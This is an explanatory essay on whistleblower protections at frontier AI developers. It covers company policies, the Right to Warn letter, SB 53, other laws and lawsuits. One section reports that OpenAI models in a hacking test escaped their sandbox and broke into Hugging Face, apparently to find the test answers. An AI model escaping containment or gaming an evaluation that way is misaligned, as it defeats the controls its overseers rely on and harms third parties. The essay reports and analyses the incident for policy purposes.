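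Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, documenting its findings and correcting any breach. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those that were not substantiated. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may choose whether to tell the public. The framework sets no deadline for responding to the employee who made the report. A model released just after one quarterly update could be in use for nearly three months before the board received the next.

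The two companies could therefore respond quite differently to a concern about the same empty log. OpenAI accepts almost any concern about harm but might do no more than review it. Anthropic's channel accepts fewer concerns, but the company must investigate those that qualify.

Anthropic promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. The second promise covers criticism, but Anthropic's list of governance commitments includes no similar promise about confidential information. The engineer could say publicly that she thinks Anthropic tests too little and still be unsure whether she may describe the log. Any right she has to take the log to a regulator comes from the law, so it doesn't depend on what the framework includes.

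About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the framework's main procedures. The reviewer might notice that nobody had investigated a report, but is not asked to judge whether an investigator reached the right conclusion.

AIWI initially reacted favourably to the December policy, calling Anthropic the first major developer to publish such a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, and the first to commit publicly to monitoring how well its channel works. AIWI could not tell what Anthropic would measure or how. It also wanted to know how the policy fits with the unpublished ones, and on what legal basis Anthropic describes an internal report about a breach as protected from retaliation. The legal basis matters because a statutory right would still apply if Anthropic changed its policy.

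### Who else has published a policy

In December 2025, AIWI counted two of six major developers that had published their whistleblowing policies. The other four, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had published nothing or only fragments. All six acknowledge having a policy of some kind. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had one but kept it private, while Google pointed to its public code of conduct.

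Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could push other developers to follow. There has been little evidence of this since. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no clear reporting channel at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged all three to adopt and publicise a policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the institute thought Meta's conduct undermined it, including its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. At least one developer has resisted the campaign. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

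Publishing a policy does a developer little harm, since rules on who receives a report contain no trade secrets. It also helps its own staff. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's channel or did not understand it, and one respondent to AIWI's survey felt uncomfortable asking. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal reporting. An employee can read a public policy at home without anyone noticing.

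A policy still doesn't show how often staff use the channel or what happens to them afterwards. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes such figures, whereas 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Until AI developers do the same, outsiders must judge these channels mainly by their written rules and by the disputes that reach the press.

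### The company as its own investigator

The argument for starting inside is weakest once the engineer has filed her report, because the people who decide whether she is right work for the company or sit on its board, and many of them gain if the launch succeeds. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially when the company's legal department handles the reports. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government. OpenAI's move from Legal to Compliance partly answers this objection. But the policy does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could prevent the engineer from seeing them if she later sued for retaliation.

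The engineer might well need to sue if the company dismisses her and cites her performance. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and their contracts typically preserve that discretion whatever an internal policy promises. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy that would make its ban on retaliation enforceable beyond what statutes already provide. A company can sincerely forbid retaliation, decide that none took place, and leave the engineer unable to challenge that decision in court on the policy alone. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the former staff and the company disagree about whether a dismissal was punishment for speaking up or a response to misconduct.

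Reporting internally first may also be riskier than going straight to a regulator. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. Combined with the finding that 75% of award winners started inside, this would make retaliation about six times as likely for people who report internally first as for everyone else (95/75 divided by 5/25). This is only a rough estimate, because the two percentages describe different groups. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since an employer cannot retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. Some statutes also favour reporting externally. For example, the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also reported to the Commission.

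Retaliation can also come late. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave no credit in any of its eight sets of scores for monitoring retaliation for at least twelve months after an investigation. OpenAI has since added its follow-up at 30 to 45 days, which would miss a poor annual review or a small bonus the next winter. One respondent to AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, more than outright dismissal. Such consequences are the hardest to trace to a report.

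### What internal rules can add to the law

Defenders of internal channels can point out that a company can protect reports that no statute covers. OpenAI's examples of a safety concern include misleading outputs, gaps in red-teaming and emerging risks from new capabilities. Many of these break no law, so whistleblower statutes mostly don't cover them. OpenAI's policy also covers interns and contractors, and AIWI noted with approval that it opens the anonymous channel to everyone, whereas SB 53 protects a narrower group. Anthropic's limit on non-disparagement terms covers even job applicants. A company can also add a new kind of risk to its policy in a week, while a legislature may take years to change a statute.

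The value of this breadth depends on whether the company honours it, and a developer could settle some of the doubt itself. AIWI's standard for a public policy includes a clear statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, and for whom. A company can add that statement without new legislation. It might reasonably hesitate, since a poor performer who expects to lose their job could file a report first and sue afterwards, but a court could throw out such a claim if the company had kept decent records. Where a developer offers no enforceable right, employees have to rely on the goodwill of whoever is in charge at the time.

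Management is most likely to respond with goodwill when it did not know about the problem. AIWI advises insiders to consider how likely that is before they report. If the team's manager hid the skipped test, everyone above that manager has a reason to want it found, and the engineer can expect a quick fix even from a channel with no legal force. If the chief executive approved the shortcut, the engineer is asking the chief executive's subordinates to investigate their own boss. OpenAI's policy has no separate route for that case. Anthropic guarantees a recipient on the board for concerns about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but does not expressly guarantee one for concerns about the chief executive, who makes the final decision on most risk reports together with that officer. For high-stakes concerns, AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before reporting internally, which the engineer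 would have to do before Friday.

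## The case for a right to go outside the company

Suppose the engineer reports the empty test log, and Compliance replies that the head of the launch knew about the missing test and accepted the risk. The matter may end there inside the company. Critics of self-governance think she should then be able to tell someone the company does not control, without losing her job or her shares.

### Judging a launch while needing it

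The head of the launch could be honest and still get this wrong. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, told the US Senate in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that there is no agreed way to measure the risks a model poses, so even careful developers don't know how much testing is enough. They also need billions of dollars from investors and have competitors close behind. At some companies, Toner said, the launch date therefore determines how much safety work gets done. When the standard is vague and a delay is expensive, a manager will tend to conclude that last year's test result still holds.

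Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had also seen a challenge to management fail, this time at board level. In November 2023 OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid", but he was back within days and both women left the board. They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board* (2024), they called on governments to regulate, concluding that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern*, 2024).

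Both former directors have reason to think poorly of the managers who stayed after they left, and a boardroom fight over a chief executive's candour is weak evidence of how a company handles a skipped test. But the directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, which no hotline has. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that developers' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

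The company also writes the rules it applies. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework as "a living document", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, and has since issued a second version. An employee who relies on a threshold may later find that the company has changed it.

### What a quiet hotline tells outsiders

Outsiders would learn little even from the number of reports a hotline receives. If one developer has 40 serious safety problems in a year and its staff report one in ten, while another has five and its staff report four in five, each hotline gets four reports. If the first developer then wins its employees' trust and they start reporting four in five, its total rises to 32 and it looks eight times worse.

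AIWI's campaign asks developers, at a minimum, to publish their reporting policies, so that job applicants can judge a company's protections and lawmakers can spot gaps. Reporting systems vary a good deal in quality, and AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The campaign also asks for evidence of how the channels work in practice, such as how many people left the company after reporting, how satisfied they were with the outcome, and whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they trust the channel.

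AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Good management may explain both the frequent reports and the fewer lawsuits, but the result still makes it hard to treat a lack of reports as a sign that a company is healthy.

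Better statistics would help outsiders judge the channel, but they would not give the engineer anyone else to tell.

### The June 2024 letter

The best-known demand for a way to report concerns outside the company is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published on 4 June 2024. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

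The letter's thirteen signatories are a small fraction of the industry, and not all of them had a grievance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

The signatories asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other benefits.
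2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those recipients, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

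The signatories argued that developers know much more than they are required to disclose. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements let them complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that ordinary whistleblower law falls short because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

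Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate that gap with a hypothetical company whose model could plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a crime in this, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to speak cannot be sure of that. The two lawyers compare the case to Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled on Napster, others had launched services that used slightly different technology, and the legal position of those services was unsettled until the Supreme Court ruled in 2005.

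The fourth request was the most controversial, although it is narrower than it first looks. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous reporting process once an adequate one exists, but claimed the freedom to go public if there is no such process or it has failed. A developer worried about leaks could therefore reduce the risk by creating one. Signatories William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler defended the letter on roughly these grounds, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

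### Telling a regulator

Few people in this debate object to letting the engineer tell a government agency. Officials have no product to launch and can keep information confidential, and some can demand the rest of the records. Such reporting is well established in securities law. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

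The most serious objection concerns trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* offers a compromise that would protect only reports to a designated office or hotline that can handle sensitive material securely. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, is less restrictive and would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. On the podcast *A Right to Warn* (Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja, 2025), Bullock said that the drafters wanted a bill that demanded as little as possible, and that naming an office would commit the government to running it. The drawback is that a congressional office, though it may be suitable for a report of a skipped test, is a poor place to store instructions for making a pathogen.

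Bullock also pointed out a flaw in the bill. It covers "lawful" disclosures, while the exception in federal trade-secret law is for people reporting suspected violations of law. Someone who gives officials a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law might therefore be protected by neither. He thought a judge might still protect such a person on public-policy grounds, but an employee has to decide whether to speak up before knowing how a judge would rule.

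Regulators can also waste time on mistaken alarms. One example from the podcast was a Google employee who claimed that one of the company's early chatbots was sentient. Bullock said the bill would filter out such reports by requiring a "substantial and specific" danger, but he accepted that this requirement might also exclude someone with good evidence of a serious risk who cannot yet say what form the harm will take. With a new technology, that could be the warning officials most need. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried, because courts applying the same standard to federal employees have not made them wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

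Even the critics question whether telling a regulator achieves much. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Bullock, said it was not obvious how useful it would be to inform a government that might do nothing. As Just Security points out, the safety laws in California and New York don't empower regulators to halt a deployment, so the engineer's report might not delay Friday's launch at all. Bullock conceded that the government could do very little at the time, but argued that it has to gather information before it can regulate well.

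A report could still help an investigation. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that in autumn 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and that the Federal Trade Commission began looking into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Agencies would also need staff to handle reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), a study of 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, recommends adequate staff and funding, along with anonymity, financial rewards and advice for people still deciding whether to report.

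### Telling a private safety organisation

Much of the expertise that regulators lack is in private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio (Fortune, 2026). A biologist at one of them might be able to tell the engineer in an afternoon whether the old test result applies to the new model. If it does, she can drop the matter before it reaches an official or a newspaper. This supports the letter's request that staff be able to consult an independent organisation, even one that cannot stop a launch.

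Bullock disagrees. Commenting on OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, he wrote that he knew of no law under which disclosure to outside safety groups was protected and that "IMO it probably shouldn't be", as Nolan reported. He withheld judgment on the dismissals. He gave no reasons there, but his earlier work with Arnold suggests some, warning that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a developer could acquire a rival's model weights by poaching one employee with access.

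The objection still has force when staff go to an evaluator rather than a competitor. Anyone can set up a safety organisation, and a small non-profit may be easier to hack than a developer. Evaluators also rely on developers' trust to get access. Beth Barnes of METR, who once worked at OpenAI, has said that she wants a reputation for honouring agreements so that developers can trust her with confidential information. If staff could pass files to METR whenever they liked, developers might stop granting it access, and it would then learn less from the companies themselves.

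Critics could answer most of this with a short list of approved recipients. Toner has proposed that a federal authority license AI auditors, whom she describes as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. Under her plan, companies would share confidential information with vetted auditors, and a legislature could let employees do the same. The trade-secret exception is a partial precedent, since it already covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about suspected lawbreaking. Lawyers are also private third parties, but they have a professional duty of confidentiality. A similar duty for licensed auditors should meet much of the concern about secrecy, though it would not answer the objection that employees should not choose who sees the company's files.

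Developers can let employees speak to outsiders before a law requires it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that confidentiality agreements may make staff nervous about sharing information with external reviewers, and suggests that management explain exactly what employees may tell them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let evaluators like METR verify its safety practices. It could easily add a written assurance that staff may answer those evaluators' questions frankly, but this would not help an employee whose concern falls outside the questions the company has agreed to.

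### Telling the press or the public

Publicity can work when officials can't or won't act. Rozenshtein said he would have thought the federal bill had "a lot more bite" if it also protected disclosures to the New York Times. One of his reasons was timing. Some forecasters expected the most important developments in AI within a few years, and a regulator still building its capacity may act too late. Kokotajlo noted that OpenAI changed its exit agreements only under public pressure. But those were employment contracts, and publishing them revealed nothing about how to build or misuse a model.

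Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued against the fourth request on the day of the letter. He supported whistleblower protections in some form, but thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose dangerous information on their own judgement. He also thought it would damage an arrangement that had served them well, in which they could talk publicly about catastrophic risk as long as they kept the company's secrets. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Rozenshtein similarly worried that strong whistleblower laws in general might lead companies to screen applicants for loyalty or let fewer people see each result. Restricting access in this way would also make an anonymous reporter easier to identify.

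Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is encouraging, but it concerns objections raised inside the company, and Achiam mostly feared what people might say outside it. Mowshowitz, who is often scathing about OpenAI, took a position between theirs. He thought the fourth request went too far, but considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist someone for sounding the alarm. Such a commitment would reduce L, the loss from punishment in the earlier inequality, but the employee could still be fired.

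Bullock replied to Rozenshtein that people can still go to the press anonymously, since newspapers have experience protecting sources. This works better when 500 people have access to a document than when only five do.

The content of a disclosure probably matters as much as the recipient. Reporting that a company skipped a test reveals nothing dangerous, but posting the model's weights would be indefensible even if the company had broken all its promises. A rule that protected the first and excluded the second would satisfy some of the letter's critics, though not those who think a company must be able to trust its staff with any confidential information.

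Someone would still have to decide when the other processes had failed. If the employee decides, Achiam's objection applies again, and if the company decides, it still has a conflict of interest. A fixed waiting period would avoid both problems, but one long enough for a proper investigation would end well after the engineer's model had gone on sale.

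## The case for making pledges legally binding

Whistleblower laws do little for an engineer who reports that their employer skipped a promised safety test if skipping it was legal. Legislators could protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law, or they could make the promise legally binding. If the law requires a developer to follow its own published safety framework, skipping a test in that framework is a violation, and ordinary whistleblower law already covers an employee who reports it.

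Government officials and company investigators can both check a broken promise more easily than an opinion about danger. To confirm that a company skipped a test it had promised, for example, they need only its published framework and the empty test log. California made safety pledges legally binding in SB 53.

### What California requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

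Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company decides what to promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the non-profit watchdog the Midas Project, on how little this demands: "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

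The company must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments under the framework, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose the engineer's employer has promised in its framework to run a new biological test before every release. Releasing the model on Friday without the test would breach the framework. Presenting the previous model's result as the new one's in the release report would probably be a separate violation. If a manager honestly and reasonably thought the old result still applied, the company might have a defence against the charge of misleading the public, but the good-faith exemption does not cover the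 missing test.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which varies with the seriousness of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to persuade a large developer to delay a launch. The law probably matters more for what it lets employees do.

### Who may report a breach

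SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or private safety groups, so the law would not have helped the former OpenAI staff who wanted to warn the public in 2024.

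The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

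SB 53's danger provision covers only catastrophic risks, so an employee who thinks a flaw might kill 30 people cannot rely on it. If the flaw also breaches the developer's framework, the law protects the employee for reporting the breach, however many people might die. Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic. This is accurate for warnings of danger but leaves out reports of a breach.

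The definition of a covered employee is narrow too. An engineer who works on the launch and happens to open the test log might fall outside it, and Winshell criticised the late amendments for this kind of restriction. But an older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague able to correct it, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, explains. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside its own definition.

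Each promise in a framework therefore gives a developer's whole Californian workforce something new they can safely report, at least on paper. The narrow definition of "covered employee" mainly hurts people who see a danger that no framework covers. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel only for covered employees, so it does not guarantee one to other staff.

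Someone who uses that channel gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, but a report accusing one of them need not go to that person. Both intervals are too long to help the engineer before Friday.

SB 53's rules for retaliation lawsuits largely match those that already apply to claims under section 1102.5. An employee who sues must show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If the claim succeeds, a judge can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. The judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, which can protect the employee's job but cannot stop the model's release.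 When deciding whether to issue that order, the judge must consider whether the punishment would deter colleagues from speaking up.

The prospect of compensation could persuade an employee to speak up. In the earlier example, the employee kept quiet because speaking up had an expected cost of $200,000 and an expected benefit of $150,000. If the employee expected to recover the full loss in half of all cases, the expected cost would fall to $110,000, and speaking up would be worthwhile. This calculation ignores the years a lawsuit can take and the strain of bringing one.

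From January 2027, the attorney general must also send the governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These summaries should provide some of the figures that AIWI could not find at any major AI company.

### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several releases in 2026. OpenAI denies it.

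The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

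OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though the company said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

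OpenAI may be right about what it meant by the framework, but an employee who read it as Calvin did would still have had a good claim to protection for reporting a breach, because the law requires only reasonable cause. The ambiguity that helps the company defend itself may also help the employee.

The September accusation involved a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three in each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

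OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. Forlini notes that OpenAI published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, including one that rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says this framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's incidents had just brought to public attention.

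Outsiders can see that the reports contain no tiers, but they can't tell why. If staff assigned tiers and OpenAI left them out, the reports may not contain the summaries that the law requires. If nobody assigned them, OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. An employee on the assessment team would know which happened and could tell the attorney general. The potential fine is small either way. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum would be $3 million.

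### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to an isolated system. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

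SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the hack did not qualify because nobody died or was injured and the harm was not catastrophic. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state agreed. The law's definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is hurt. But the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

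Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong. Pho reported that the senator also thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, a tougher bill Wiener wrote earlier, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

The reporting threshold for companies does not determine what an employee could have reported. If an OpenAI engineer had noticed the flaw in June, a warning about danger would have had to meet the catastrophic threshold, which is hard to do for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. But a developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI promised in its framework to isolate models securely during tests, and the engineer had reason to think the system was insecure, the engineer could have reported a breach of that promise without estimating the damage.

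### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York's general whistleblower law, unlike most states' laws, also protects some staff warnings about dangers even when no rule has been broken.

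Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who compares a company's records with its framework could find the empty test log even if no employee dared to mention it. But because the audits are annual, that might happen many months after the launch.

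The EU's AI Act imposes duties that go beyond a company's own promises, and Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law can enforce this protection from August 2026. It does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco or London.

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed but Meta has not. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. The code lists four such risks, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. OpenAI included all four in the framework it published for California, so breaking a promise about manipulation might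 be a reportable violation there too. A court could disagree, since SB 53 defines a framework as a set of rules for catastrophic risks.

The table sets out the main protections, with the leading federal bill for comparison.

| Law | People covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act | Lawsuit, legal fees and temporary court orders, with a strict burden of proof on the employer |
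| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of any state or federal law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can act | Lawsuit, with largely the same court rules as under SB 53 |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | Lawsuit, including reinstatement and back pay |
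| EU, AI Act Article 87 and Whistleblower Directive | Workers with contracts under EU law | A breach of the AI Act | The employer and public authorities, or the public in limited cases | Claim in a national court, where the employer must justify its treatment of the worker |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees working on AI | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Claim that the employer cannot force into private arbitration |

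### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect warnings about danger whether or not the developer had promised anything. Its standard, a "substantial and specific danger", is worded almost the same as SB 53's but has no catastrophic threshold. A flaw that might kill 30 people could therefore qualify under the federal bill, as could a national security threat that puts no one in immediate physical danger.

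Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face hack to show what the bill would add. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar standard but covers only government employees, while the laws for private companies generally deal with specific kinds of wrongdoing.

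In June 2026, Senator Grassley, the bill's sponsor, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Their amendment would also cover contractors. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which had its own whistleblower protections. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft was the best chance yet for significant federal action but had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

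In August 2026 all three were still proposals. Trahan has since put forward a revised bill called the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in early December that neither it nor its two main rivals had become law. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the amendment may be the first of these measures to succeed or fail. The accord that the White House reached with developers in September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not make pledges legally binding.

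A federal law could also remove protection, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced state rules on frameworks without making pledges binding under federal law, Californian employees would lose protection for reporting one category of violations.

### False safety claims under older laws

False safety claims can also break laws that aren't specific to AI. A company that falsely tells customers it tests every model may be deceiving them, as a carmaker would be if it lied about crash testing. Under section 1102.5, an employee in California could report the deception as a violation of consumer law, even if no one's life was at risk.

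California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 provides only for fines. In this case, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

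OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state claims that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The court has not yet decided between these accounts.

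Other plaintiffs have used consumer law similarly. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had drafted the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can sue under the older Unfair Competition Law if they show that they lost money or property. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law over the dangers of ChatGPT, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. SB 53's threshold counts only the harm from a single incident, so even a hundred separate deaths linked to a chatbot would not meet it.

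Securities law protects investors rather than customers. It already bans fraud when a private company sells shares, but a stock-market listing greatly increases the number of people who can sue and the number of statements they can sue over. If a developer's listing documents falsely stated that it tests every model for biological risks before release, and this would matter to a reasonable investor, people who bought the shares could sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also protect an employee who reported suspected securities fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already listed.

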